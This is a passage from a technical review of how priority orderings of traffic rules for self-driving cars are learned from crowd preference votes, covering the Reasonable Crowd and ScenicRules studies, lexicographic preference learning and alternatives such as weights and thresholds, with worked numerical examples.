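a = |n(x) − n(y)| / (n(x) + n(y)),

where n(x) is the number of annotators who preferred x. This is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. When 10 of 14 annotators picked the same video, for instance, a was 6/14, or about 0.43.

### What the models got right

The researchers compared the experts' rulebook with several models they trained on the labels. Each model predicted which drive was more reasonable using only the differences between the two drives' 14 violation scores.

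Logistic regression multiplies each difference in violations between two drives by a learned weight and adds up the results. This is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model in which a drive's score is a weighted sum of its violations. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses the same probability formula, but the score is a reward summed along the trajectory. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the formula with weights on driving costs, but infers preferences from simulated passengers' emotion scores instead of collecting votes.

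A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual rules, and a random forest takes the majority vote of many such trees. The researchers trained each model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, without splitting any scenario between the training and test sets. They rotated the test portion, then repeated the whole procedure ten times.

The researchers used a small decision tree to rank the 118 pairs that the rulebook left unranked, so that they could compare the rulebook fairly with models that rank every pair.

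| Model | Agreement with the labels | Annotators who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook, on the 1,564 pairs it ranks | 78.9% | not reported |
| Rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 70.5% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 61.4% |

The first three models that cover every pair are easy to interpret. Their accuracies differ by less than three percentage points, about as much as the results varied between test runs, so the study gives little reason to prefer one of them on accuracy. The random forest was more accurate, but its many trees make it hard to tell why it chose a particular drive. A model with high overall accuracy can also make serious errors. In one pair, both the random forest and logistic regression chose a drive that hit a pedestrian over one that hit a vehicle, which the rulebook could not do.

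The researchers tested a priority ordering that experts had set by hand, and trained only other kinds of model for comparison. Sorting the weights from logistic regression would not give a priority ordering, because each rule's score has its own units. Helou and colleagues left finding the best-fitting rulebook to future work. Their 78.9% measures how well the experts' ordering matched the crowd's judgments, but another ordering might do better, and many might do equally well.

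### Disputed pairs and the 84.1% yardstick

All the models did much worse where annotators disagreed.

| Agreement a | Share choosing the more popular drive | Pairs | Rulebook with tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 54.3% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
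| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 90.4% | 93.3% |

On the most disputed pairs, logistic regression did barely better than chance, partly because the labels for these pairs are unreliable. Suppose 55% of all drivers would prefer x to y. If 24 of them vote, x wins only about 69% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Even a model that always predicted the choice most drivers prefer would match only about 69% of the majority votes on such pairs.

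Among annotators who judged at least ten different pairs, the median annotator agreed with the labels 84.1% of the time. This is a useful benchmark for the models, but a model could score higher, because the labels combine many people's votes, while individual annotators sometimes disagree with the majority or make mistakes. A model that always predicted the combined view would score 100%.

The figure also depends on which pairs the researchers chose. If every pair in the table above were at the midpoint of its band, about 83% of votes would go to the more popular drive. With easier pairs, the median annotator would have scored higher without judging driving any better.

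Helou and colleagues conclude that models using a small number of rules perform about as well as human annotators. But the last column of the model table compares each model with each annotator on the pairs that annotator judged, and even the random forest did worse than 61.4% of the annotators. The annotators had a slight advantage because their own votes helped determine the labels.

The rulebook in *ScenicRules* disagreed with the crowd on about a fifth of the pairs, and the paper cites the 84% figure in attributing much of this gap to variation between people. That is plausible for disputed pairs, but the rulebook in Helou and colleagues, with its added tree, also got about 100 of the 763 nearly unanimous pairs wrong, more than a quarter of all its errors. The random forest used the same 14 scores and got only about 50 of these pairs wrong. So some of the rulebook's errors come from how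 it combines the scores, and a better ordering might avoid them.

### What the errors suggested about the rules

Helou and colleagues also looked at individual pairs on which the rulebook and the crowd disagreed. Besides the overly large clearance the rulebook required from pedestrians on the sidewalk, they found a problem with how it scored clearance from pedestrians on the road. In one pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred the drive with the worse clearance score. The other drive was much faster, and the researchers concluded that the required gap should grow more steeply with speed. The rule's priority could stay the same, but someone who looked only at the votes might have wrongly moved it down the ordering.

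The votes are weaker evidence for the missing rule on yielding at crosswalks. In the paper's example, 13 of 20 annotators chose one drive, and 20 coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. But the law is reason enough to include the rule. Comfort rules are also missing, and the researchers note that comfort is hard to judge from a simulation.

Anyone who adjusts a threshold because of these pairs needs to test the new threshold on different pairs. Otherwise the rule will fit the pairs that prompted the change, and nobody will know whether it fits any others.

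### What annotators could not see

The videos came from an old version of Motional's driving simulator and didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened. About 14% of the pairs included a collision, and the rulebook ranked collisions above everything else. If an annotator couldn't see a collision, we can't infer from their vote how much they mind collisions.

Speed is also hard to judge on video, and the required distance from pedestrians depends on speed. The dataset has no traffic lights, stop signs or cyclists, and it covers only sunny weather on two simple maps, one urban and one suburban.

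The other road users in the videos also followed fixed paths whatever the car did. On a real road, a driver who sees a car pulling out may brake, so that a potential crash becomes only an inconvenience. This difference particularly affects the rule on yielding, which is about whether the car makes another vehicle change course. Because annotators never saw this happen, they had to imagine the inconvenience, and some may have judged only whether the vehicles touched.

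The researchers chose scenarios for variety and difficulty, and did not intend the drives to represent safe behaviour. That suits a study of trade-offs, but a model that is 80% accurate on these pairs would not necessarily make the right choice 80% of the time in ordinary traffic.

### Choosing pairs that isolate one conflict

Helou and colleagues recommend that later datasets use active learning, which chooses each question based on the answers so far. To learn a priority ordering, one could keep a list of the orderings still possible and ask about the pair of drives that would rule out the most orderings, whichever drive the person judges more reasonable.

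In the earlier example with clearance, lane keeping and path length, asking which of trajectories *b* and *c* is more reasonable leaves two or four of the six orderings, depending on the answer. The average is 3.3 if all six orderings are equally likely. Asking about two drives that differ only on clearance and lane keeping leaves three orderings, whichever drive is chosen.

A pair of drives that sets two rules against two others would also halve the possible orderings. But the answer would involve four rules, and a badly chosen threshold in any one could make it wrong. With only two rules in conflict, researchers can also vary the size of each violation and see whether the preference changes.

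Many active learning methods ask about the cases in which the model's predictions are least certain, as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. When people compare drives, this could waste many votes. In the Reasonable Crowd data, the models' confidence correlated with the agreement between annotators, at 0.66 for logistic regression and 0.73 for the random forest. The least certain predictions therefore tended to be about pairs on which people disagreed, and more votes on those pairs may only confirm the disagreement.

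Researchers also have to decide where to get new pairs for people to compare. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026), which presents a way to learn what a controller should aim for, describes two options. One is to select varied pairs whose ranking is uncertain from a fixed collection. The other is to generate new pairs with the controller learned so far, which can supply conflicts that the collection lacks.

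### Newer driving-preference data

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating one conflict at scale. Its dataset has 5,730 pairs from recorded real traffic, each consisting of a human driver's actual drive and an alternative. In 3,289 pairs, one drive strays from its lane but makes more progress, the other stays in lane but makes less, and both have perfect scores on everything else. The human strays in some of these pairs and the alternative does in others.

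The annotator chose the human's path in 608 of the 663 test pairs of this kind. Song and colleagues report that this held whether the human had left the lane to make progress or given up progress to stay in the lane. Neither ordering of the two rules can explain both preferences. The right priority may depend on the situation, or the human paths may have been better in ways that the scores don't measure. The lane score is also only a yes or no, so it doesn't show how far each car strayed.

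The remaining pairs differ only in progress. In 304 of 503 test pairs, the annotator preferred the slower human drive. No ordering of the measured rules can explain that preference, so the scores must be missing something, perhaps courtesy or caution.

These results depend on the judgment of the paper's main author, who labelled the whole test set, and nobody measured whether others would agree. For the much larger training set, the researchers assumed that the human's path was better in the lane-keeping pairs and had the language model GPT-5 label the rest.

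Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, asked 21 people about seven pairs of drives, each designed around one main difference. Their ordering put safety first, then ending close to the target, then a short path, and it matched 124 of 146 votes, or 84.9%. Putting closeness to the target above safety gave the same result, because no pair set the two against each other. The votes therefore support ranking both above path length, but not ranking either above the other.

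Seven of 20 people chose a drive that hit a cyclist, although everyone had rejected a collision with a car. Pohl and colleagues suspect that the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified overhead drawings. A survey could check this by asking people afterwards whether the car had hit anyone.

Other recent datasets are larger or more realistic, but none was built by asking people to settle a conflict between two rules. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters at the self-driving company Waymo scored three trajectories per situation from 0 to 10. Their instructions were to deduct two points for a major infraction (safety, legality or reaction time) and one point for a minor one (unnecessary braking or inefficiency). Two minor infractions therefore lower the score as much as one major one, although raters can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. Priorities learned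 from these scores would partly be the ones Waymo wrote into the instructions.

For *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged 33,577 two-second stretches of human driving, mostly from places where a rule-based score was low. They said whether the driving was reasonable and briefly explained why. If they accept a drive that leaves its lane, something must have taken priority over lane keeping, but the verdict alone doesn't show what, because there is no alternative drive for comparison. *DriveCombo* (2026) includes questions about conflicting traffic rules, but uses them to test AI models and doesn't record people's preferences.

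Sun and colleagues also reused pairs from *DriveCritic* and removed those without a clear preference, leaving 862. This filtering is reasonable for testing a model, but it makes the test easier. In the Reasonable Crowd data, the random forest's accuracy ranged from 60.9% on the most disputed pairs to 93.3% on the least disputed, so accuracy on a filtered dataset is a poor guide to accuracy on an unfiltered one.

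How a study asks its questions also matters. *CHOP* (2026), on robot navigation, lets annotators answer "both bad" or "no preference" but leaves those answers out of the training data. They would be worth keeping for learning a priority ordering, since "no preference" is the closest thing to evidence of a tie. A self-driving survey in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) asks people how confident they are and why they made their choices.

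Helou and colleagues also recommended asking for comments after each choice, mainly to improve the quality of the answers. People's reasons could also help infer the ordering when several rules might explain the same choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records reasons as labels such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path" in an off-road navigation simulator. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, so someone who says they chose a drive for its clearance should also judge a pair of drives that differ only in clearance and compliance with one other rule.

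## Searching for the ordering that fits best

Helou and colleagues tested one expert-written ordering and left the search for a better one to future work. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) ran such a search for *ScenicRules*, using the same crowd's votes. They could not try every ordering of the 19 rules, so they ordered groups of rules instead, starting from an ordering of their own and changing it step by step.

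The default ordering puts safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules, social interpretability (rules that make the car's behaviour easier for others to predict) and precautionary measures. The search does not change the priorities within each group, which follow principles set in advance, such as giving rules equal rank or putting those about vulnerable road users first.

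### Swapping groups until nothing improves

The search begins by counting how many of the crowd's preferences the starting ordering gets right. It then swaps each pair of groups in turn, recounts, and undoes the swap. After trying every pair, it keeps the swap that raised the count most and repeats the process from the new ordering. It stops when no swap raises the count.

A more cautious variant swaps only adjacent groups. Chang and colleagues suggest it for cases where engineers largely trust the starting ordering, because it preserves more of the original structure. A group can still move a long way, but only if every step raises the count.

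Suppose there are three groups of rules, A, B and C, and ten people vote on each conflict between two groups. They put B over A by 7 votes to 3, C over B by 6 to 4, and A over C by 8 to 2. The ordering A, B, C, from highest priority to lowest, agrees with 3 votes on the first conflict, 4 on the second and 8 on the third, for a total of 15 out of 30. Swapping A and B raises this to 19, swapping B and C raises it to 17, and swapping A and C leaves it at 15. The search therefore moves to B, A, C. From there the three possible swaps give 15, 13 and 11, all lower than 19, so the search stops.

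| Ordering | Votes it agrees with | Where the search stops if it starts here |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 15 | B, A, C |
| A, C, B | 17 | A, C, B |
| B, A, C | 19 | B, A, C |
| B, C, A | 13 | B, A, C |
| C, A, B | 11 | B, A, C |
| C, B, A | 15 | C, B, A |

In this example B, A, C is the best ordering, but the search doesn't find it from every starting point. Reaching it from A, C, B takes two swaps, and the search never makes the first because that swap lowers the count. An engineer who starts there gets an ordering that no single swap can improve and could easily mistake it for the best one.

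### Majorities that go round in a circle

The majorities put B over A, A over C, and C over B. Because these preferences form a cycle, every ordering contradicts at least one majority. Matching all three would satisfy 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 votes, but no ordering satisfies more than 19. The ordering B, A, C contradicts only the narrowest majority.

If the same ten people voted on all three conflicts, at least one of them must have put A above C, C above B and B above A. A person with a consistent ordering can side with at most two of the three majorities, so ten such people can cast at most 20 votes for them, and here there are 21. Perhaps the three conflicts came up in different traffic situations and that person's priorities changed with the situation. Consistent people can also produce a cycle when the majorities are smaller. If A had beaten C by 7 votes to 3 instead of 8 to 2, the votes could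 have come from four people with the ordering B, A, C, three with C, B, A and three with A, C, B.

The Reasonable Crowd labels rule out cycles between drives in the same scenario, but groups of rules can still form a cycle because the conflict between groups A and B may come from one scenario and the conflict between B and C from another.

The labels also don't record how close each vote was. Chang and colleagues score an ordering by the share of labelled pairs it gets right, so a pair that split 6 to 4 counts as much as one that split 8 to 2. If each conflict in the example counted once, B, A, C would tie with A, C, B and with C, B, A, because each agrees with two of the three majorities. The search would keep whichever it tried first.

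### Results on the crowd's votes

Chang and colleagues report the following agreement with the crowd's labels.

| Version | Agreement rate | Tested on pairs not used for tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Default ordering | 80.9% | Yes, nothing was tuned |
| Default ordering, tuned rule parameters | 81.8% | Yes |
| Separate ordering per scenario, swapping neighbours | 85.08% | No such test reported |
| Separate ordering per scenario, swapping any two groups | 85.97% | No such test reported |
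| Separate ordering per scenario, trying every ordering | 85.97% | No such test reported |

The default ordering did slightly better than the experts' rulebook in Helou and colleagues with its added decision tree (78.4%) and slightly worse than the random forest (82.3%). These differences are small, given that the results varied by about two percentage points between test runs.

Rule parameters are settings such as the distance a car must keep from a parked vehicle. To tune them, Chang and colleagues started with the highest rule, tried several values for each of its settings, kept the value that agreed best with the votes, and moved down to the next rule. They worked from the top because a higher rule settles a comparison before the lower ones matter. They split the data into training and test sets the same way as the earlier study. The gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the variation between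 test runs. A run-by-run comparison might show that the gain is reliable, but they don't report one.

The separate orderings keep the safety-critical group on top and rearrange the other four groups for each scenario. Over the whole dataset, the default ordering gets 1,362 of the 1,682 pairs right (80.97%). Swapping neighbouring groups raises that to 1,431, and swapping any two groups raises it to 1,446. Trying every ordering does no better, so the swap search found the best result possible for the dataset as a whole, and it needed only two passes.

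Four groups have only 24 orderings, so a computer can try them all. Searching by swaps is more useful for larger problems. Seven groups have 5,040 orderings but only 21 possible swaps per pass. However, nobody has checked whether the search still finds the best ordering for seven groups on these data.

### What changes when a rule's formula changes

Chang and colleagues also kept the priorities fixed and rewrote some of the rules. The original formulas agree with 80.97% of the labels.

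| Change to the formula | Agreement rate | Pairs with a different preferred drive | Pairs that a different rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance: add up all violations instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Clearance: sort vehicles into front, left and right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Correct side of the road: check only the car's centre instead of the whole car | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

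The best and worst of these differ by 2.7 points, three times the gain from tuning the parameters. An engineer who scored the correct-side rule by the car's centre would start with a worse fit, and the search might then move road compliance up or down to compensate for the poor formula.

The change in how vehicles are sorted into front, left and right is a bigger problem for learning priorities. It gave 251 pairs a different deciding rule but changed which drive the rulebook ranked higher in only 23 pairs, so in most of the 251 a different rule produced the same ranking. The crowd's votes record only which drive people preferred, not why, so an ordering can match the votes on such pairs even when the wrong rule decides them.

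### Does the right ordering depend on the situation?

Chang and colleagues take the rise in agreement from 81% to 86% as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. The idea itself is plausible. They point out that keeping its distance should matter more for a car with weak brakes, and that predictable behaviour should matter more at a busy intersection, where hesitation confuses other drivers. They also describe one scenario, with pedestrians walking close to the car, in which the tuned ordering differs sensibly from the default.

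The search accepts only changes that improve the fit, so on the pairs used for tuning, a separate ordering for a scenario can never do worse than the default. It does better whenever any of the 24 orderings happens to fit that scenario's labels more closely. Some gain was therefore almost certain, whether or not priorities depend on context.

Each scenario has about 18 pairs on average, and some of their labels will have nothing to do with priorities. People may have reacted to something that no rule measures, or the vote may have been close enough to go either way. Suppose that in every scenario there are four such pairs on which two orderings disagree, and that each label is in effect a coin flip. The default ordering gets two of the four right on average. Whichever ordering turns out to fit better gets

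(2 × 4 + 8 × 3 + 6 × 2)/16 = 2.75

right on average, because the 16 equally likely outcomes include 2 in which one ordering gets all four, 8 in which one gets three, and 6 in which they tie. That is a gain of 0.75 pairs per scenario from luck alone, and it would disappear on new pairs. The reported gain is 84 pairs over 92 scenarios, or 0.91 per scenario.

This calculation uses only two orderings, and choosing among 24 allows a larger gain from luck. It also treats the four labels as independent, which they aren't. A scenario has about six drives, so each drive appears in about six of the 18 pairs. If people disliked one drive for its jerky steering, which none of the tested rules measures, several labels would shift together, and the search could match all of them by moving one group. In the extreme case where a scenario's four labels all favor the same ordering, the average gain from luck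 is two pairs per scenario.

The gain may still be at least partly real. A test on pairs that the search hadn't used would show how much, but Chang and colleagues report none for the separate orderings. The project's documentation, ScenicRules' *Evaluation against Human Preferences*, says the search used "the training split" but gives no test results for individual scenarios either.

A simpler comparison, with the best single ordering for all 92 scenarios, is also missing. The separate orderings were compared with the default, which was not fitted to the votes, so part of the gain might come from using one better ordering everywhere. Finding that ordering would take only 24 trials. If it reached, say, 84%, context would explain much less of the gain.

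*Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) gives an idea, from a different field, of how much worse a fitted ordering can do on new cases. In the study, 69 business students rated 16 notebook computers that differed in price, memory, brand, processor speed and hard drive. Kohli and Jedidi fitted a weighted score and several kinds of strict ordering to each student's ratings. For 46 students, some kind of strict ordering described the ratings about as well as the weighted score did. These orderings agreed with about 93% of the students' comparisons between computers, a figure converted from the paper's rank correlations. Kohli and Jedidi then left out one computer at a time, fitted the ordering again, and predicted how the student would compare the missing computer with the others. Agreement fell to about 89%.

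That is a loss of four points, even though each student's ordering was fitted to up to 120 comparisons. The separate orderings for driving gained five points with about 18 pairs each. The notebook result was also slightly inflated, because the researchers had used all 16 computers to choose which kind of ordering to fit.

The same design would work for driving. Researchers could leave out one drive per scenario, tune the ordering on the remaining drives, and predict the pairs that include the omitted drive. They would need to recompute the labels without the votes on that drive, because the scores used to make the labels depend on every vote in the scenario.

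Even a good ordering for one scenario would be of limited use, since a car will rarely meet the same scenario again. Researchers would need to find which features of a situation require a different ordering. They could group the scenarios by a feature the car can detect, such as pedestrians near the lane, then tune one ordering for each group and test it on other scenarios of the same kind. Each search would then also have far more than 18 pairs to use.

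Lexicographic preference trees can represent such an ordering. As *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) explains, they generalise strict priority by letting the order of importance branch. A tree might compare two drives on lane keeping first, then on comfort if both stay in lane, or on clearance from oncoming traffic if both cross the line. Because the two drives share the same traffic situation, a tree could branch on that as well. Each extra branch can fit noise, so a tree needs testing on new scenarios as much as a set of separate orderings does.

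Chang and colleagues caution that learning preferences accurately from data is still a hard problem, which they leave to future work.

### When people make no mistakes

Psychologists and marketing researchers worked on this problem before engineers applied it to driving. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) studies how to order yes-or-no clues for comparing two things. Its running example is guessing which of two German cities is larger from clues such as whether the city is a state capital. The guesser goes down the list and decides by the first clue on which the cities differ. Strict priority among traffic rules works the same way, comparing two drives by the first rule on which they differ.

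An obvious way to order the rules is by how often people preferred the drive that did better on each one, counting only comparisons in which the two drives differ on that rule. This can fail even when people follow a strict ordering perfectly. In the following example, adapted from Schmitt and Martignon with driving rules in place of their clues, each row shows how the preferred drive did compared with the other one.

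| Comparison | Pedestrian clearance | Lane keeping | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | better | worse |
| 2 | better | worse | equal |
| 3 | better | worse | better |
| 4 | equal | better | better |

Pedestrian clearance is always right, the speed limit is right two times out of three, and lane keeping is right two times out of four. Ranking the rules by how often they are right therefore puts the speed limit above lane keeping, and the resulting order gets comparison 1 wrong. Lane keeping ranks last only because pedestrian clearance so often overrode it.

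Recounting the mistakes after each choice fixes this. The search puts the rule with the fewest mistakes first, removes every comparison that rule decides, and repeats with the rest. Pedestrian clearance goes first and decides comparisons 2 and 3. In the remaining two, lane keeping makes no mistakes and the speed limit makes one, so lane keeping comes second. With the speed limit last, this order gets all four comparisons right.

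Schmitt and Martignon prove that the method always finds an ordering without mistakes if one exists. The top rule of a perfect ordering makes no mistakes, so at least one such rule is always available. If the method picks a different rule that makes no mistakes, that rule decides its own comparisons correctly, and the remaining rules, kept in the order of the perfect ordering, still get the rest right. Kohli and Jedidi prove the same for features with more than two levels, such as three price bands.

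### When people do make mistakes

With noisy answers the method loses this guarantee and can do badly. In another of Schmitt and Martignon's examples, one rule gets four of six comparisons right and two wrong. Four other rules each get one comparison wrong and decide no others. The method puts the rules with the fewest mistakes first, so those four come before the better rule, and each gets wrong a comparison that the better rule would have got right. The resulting ordering gets all six comparisons wrong, while the best ordering gets only two wrong.

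They also prove that finding the best ordering for noisy answers is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is sure to find it quickly as the number of rules grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If none exists, no fast method can even guarantee an ordering whose mistakes stay within any fixed multiple of the fewest possible.

Cycles are one source of the difficulty. If every drive broke exactly one rule, each comparison would be a vote between two rules, and the best ordering would override the fewest votes needed to break every cycle. Even then, finding that ordering is NP-complete in general. But according to *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011), when there is a preference for every pair of items, a fast method can get as close to the best ordering as desired, though getting closer takes longer. That result gives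 a computational reason, too, for showing people drives that set just one rule against one other.

Ordering the drives themselves to match conflicting preferences is also NP-complete, as *Learning to Order Things* (2011) shows. This differs from ordering the rules because a list of drives can record preferences that no rule ordering can reproduce, such as preferring a drive that breaks every rule to one that breaks none.

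These results describe what happens as the number of rules grows, but a driving rulebook is small. The comparisons left undecided after applying the top few rules depend only on which rules those are, not on their order. A program can therefore find the best order for every set of two rules, use those to find the best order for every set of three, and so on. With 14 rules there are about 87 billion orders but only 16,384 sets, and with 19 rules there are 524,288 sets. An ordinary computer can process that many sets for 1,682 pairs of drives.

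Moussa and Liu (2019) use this kind of build-up, called dynamic programming, to find optimal orderings in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*. They also tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of candidates and repeatedly alters and recombines the good ones. Its orderings came very close to optimal and predicted new preferences better than a simple greedy method. Neither Helou and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report an exact search over single rules, although their data are small enough for one. An exact search would be infeasible for a rulebook of 200 rules, so the rules would have to be grouped.

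### A good fit can still have the wrong order

Learning one ordering takes a modest number of examples. Schmitt and Martignon show that, for yes-or-no clues, this number grows in proportion to the number of clues rather than the much larger number of orderings. By that standard, 1,682 pairs should be a fairly large sample for 14 or 19 rules, although pairs that share drives provide less information than the same number of unrelated pairs.

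However, the guarantee concerns how often the learned ordering predicts people's choices, and an ordering can predict well even if some of its priorities are in the wrong order. Kohli and Jedidi ran simulations in which they knew the true ordering. In one, they used a strict ordering of eight features to answer 276 comparisons among 24 products, then reversed 20% of the answers at random. The fitted orderings agreed with 80% of the answers, as the true ordering would. But the rank correlation between the fitted and true orderings averaged only 0.63, so on average about five of the 28 pairs of features were in the wrong order.

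If a priority makes no difference to the agreement rate, getting it wrong may not matter much to a seller. Kohli and Jedidi mention a study by Yee and colleagues (2007) in which about two-thirds of people used strict orderings to judge smartphones, and a seller only needs to predict most of their choices. But a car may one day face a conflict that was rare in the data, and that priority can then decide what the car does.

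### Keeping several orderings in play

A search that returns one ordering gives no hint of how close the others came. Probabilistic inference does, by assigning a probability to each. Take the 30 votes on groups A, B and C again, and assume that there is one true ordering, that all six are equally likely at the outset, and that each vote independently follows the true ordering with probability p. An ordering that agrees with k of the votes then has a probability proportional to

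p^k (1 − p)^(30−k).

| Ordering | Votes it agrees with | Probability if p = 0.7 | Probability if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 19 | 79% | 51% |
| A, C, B | 17 | 15% | 23% |
| A, B, C | 15 | 3% | 10% |
| C, B, A | 15 | 3% | 10% |
| B, C, A | 13 | 0.5% | 4% |
| C, A, B | 11 | 0.1% | 2% |

The ordering that the search found is the most likely one in both columns, but with p = 0.6 it is barely more likely than the other five combined. Some of its priorities are also much more certain than others. The orderings that put A above C have a total probability of 97%, or 84% with p = 0.6, while those that put B above A have only 83%, or 65% with p = 0.6. An engineer could accept A above C for now and use the next round of votes to check whether B belongs above A.

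These figures depend on the assumption that there is one true ordering. If different people have different orderings, or if priorities change with the situation, more votes would still raise the method's confidence in one ordering, even though no single ordering is correct.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) takes a more flexible approach that allows for contradictory preferences, whether they come from one inconsistent person or from different people who disagree. It starts from the number of times people preferred each option to each other option, and looks for a ranked list of reward functions such that people tend to prefer the option that does better under strict priority. It assumes that some lists fit better than others, but not that any list fits exactly.

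This method also learns the reward functions, whereas the methods above take the rules as given. That could help when the existing rules omit something people care about, such as comfort. But a learned function has no label, so someone would have to work out what it measures before anyone could say which traffic rule ranked highest.

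## Choosing between a strict ordering, weights and thresholds

A search for the best ordering always returns one, even if people don't judge by strict priority. Helou and colleagues report a pair that gives reason to doubt that they do. All 14 annotators preferred straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road to badly breaching clearance on the right, which contradicts the experts' ordering. If each annotator had chosen at random, all 14 would have agreed only about once in 8,000 tries.

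Moving clearance on the right above the correct-side rule would fit this pair. But the experts also ranked the correct-side rule above clearance on the left, so the move would put clearance on the right above clearance on the left too. Nobody intended that, since the experts did not rank the two clearance rules against each other.

To rule out strict priority, researchers would also need the missing second pair, in which people refuse to stray. Suppose they built that pair and people answered as follows. The numbers are invented, and the first choice imitates the real pair.

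| | Drive that strays | Drive that stays on its side | People prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 0.2 m over the centre line, enough clearance | 0.8 m short of the required clearance | Straying |
| Choice 2 | 1.5 m over the centre line, enough clearance | 0.1 m short of the required clearance | Staying |

Strict priority gets choice 1 wrong if the correct-side rule ranks first, and choice 2 wrong if clearance ranks first. Weights, thresholds and an ordering that changes with the situation can each explain both choices, but each loses some of the guarantees of strict priority.

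### Trading one breach against the other

A weighted score gives each drive x the cost

a × side(x) + b × clearance(x),

where side(x) is the distance over the line, clearance(x) is the shortfall in clearance, and the lower cost wins. Choice 1 requires 0.2a < 0.8b, and choice 2 requires 1.5a > 0.1b. Weights of a = 2 and b = 1 satisfy both, with costs of 0.4 against 0.8 in choice 1 and 3 against 0.1 in choice 2.

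The model accounts for the size of each breach, and standard methods such as logistic regression can fit it, but it has no strict priority between the rules. At these weights, a metre of clearance counts as much as half a metre on the wrong side of the road. That may be acceptable for these two rules, but if the same sum includes collisions, enough small gains elsewhere can outweigh a collision. Engineers can reduce this risk by merging only the two rules that people trade off and keeping strict priority between the merged rule and the rest.

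### Ignoring small breaches

Helou and colleagues suggest a smaller change, which is to ignore a higher rule when the breach is below a threshold learned from data. The correct-side score becomes

side_t(x) = 0 if side(x) ≤ t, and side(x) otherwise,

and strict priority then applies as before. With t = 0.3 m, the slight straying in choice 1 scores zero, so clearance decides and the straying drive wins. In choice 2 the car is 1.5 m over the line, so the correct-side rule decides.

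Any threshold from 0.2 m up to just under 1.5 m fits both choices. If people made no mistakes, four more comparisons, each testing the middle of what remains, would narrow the range to about 8 cm.

The guarantee still holds above the threshold, where no amount of clearance justifies straying further. But the car's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. It would go 30 cm over the line to gain a centimetre of clearance, but not 31 cm to gain a metre. It also has no reason to correct a breach below the threshold. Engineers can fix this second problem by adding the original correct-side rule again at the bottom of the ordering. This effectively splits the rule in two, with serious straying ranked above clearance and slight straying below it. The result is still a strict ordering, so it can't produce cycles.

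A threshold on the difference between two drives is less safe. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* learns thresholds of this kind. In terms of violation scores v, the probability that drive x counts as significantly better than drive y on a rule is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(v(y) − v(x) − ε))).

Here ε is the threshold and α measures how consistently people judge. The method learns both from the comparisons. The probability exceeds one half only when x is better by more than ε. If neither drive is significantly better, the next rule decides.

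With α = 20 and ε = 0.3, the correct-side rule decides choice 1 in favour of staying with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. Otherwise clearance decides, so the model predicts that about 88% of people will prefer straying. This smooths out the abrupt change at the threshold, but preferences can now form a cycle, as an example with three drives shows.

| Drive | Over the centre line | Short of the required clearance |
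|---|---|---|
| P | 0 m | 0.9 m |
| Q | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| R | 0.4 m | 0.1 m |

Ignoring the randomness, P and Q differ by only 0.2 m in how far they cross the line, which is too little to count, so Q wins on clearance. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because a difference of 0.4 m is large enough to count. A planner that compares candidates one at a time and keeps the winner could therefore end up with any of the three, depending on the order of comparison.

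### Letting the ordering change with the situation

Perhaps the road was empty in choice 1 and a vehicle was approaching in choice 2. Then people may follow a strict ordering in each situation, with

clearance above correct side if nobody is coming, and correct side above clearance otherwise.

This fits both choices without any trade-off, and it reflects one reason the correct-side rule exists. The two drives in a comparison share the same traffic situation, so a single ordering applies to both and no cycle can arise. But this model couldn't explain the two choices if they came from the same situation.

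With a context-dependent ordering, engineers can no longer promise that one of the two rules always outranks the other. The priority also depends on what the car perceives, so a car that fails to detect an approaching vehicle will apply the ordering meant for an empty road, just when the correct-side rule matters most. Each situation also needs its own data, which is why the better fit of the separate orderings for each scenario in *ScenicRules* was weak evidence. A compromise is to keep the ordering fixed and let the situation change the thresholds. Helou and colleagues cite earlier work that used deep learning to set each rule's margin from the context.

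A third choice can distinguish the models. Suppose one drive crosses the line by 0.4 m, while the other stays in its lane but falls 1 m short on clearance. The weighted score favours crossing, which scores 0.8 against 1 for staying in the lane. The threshold model favours staying because 0.4 m exceeds its 0.3 m threshold. The context-dependent ordering favours crossing on an empty road and staying when a vehicle is coming.

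### Writing a rule as a formula with a degree of satisfaction

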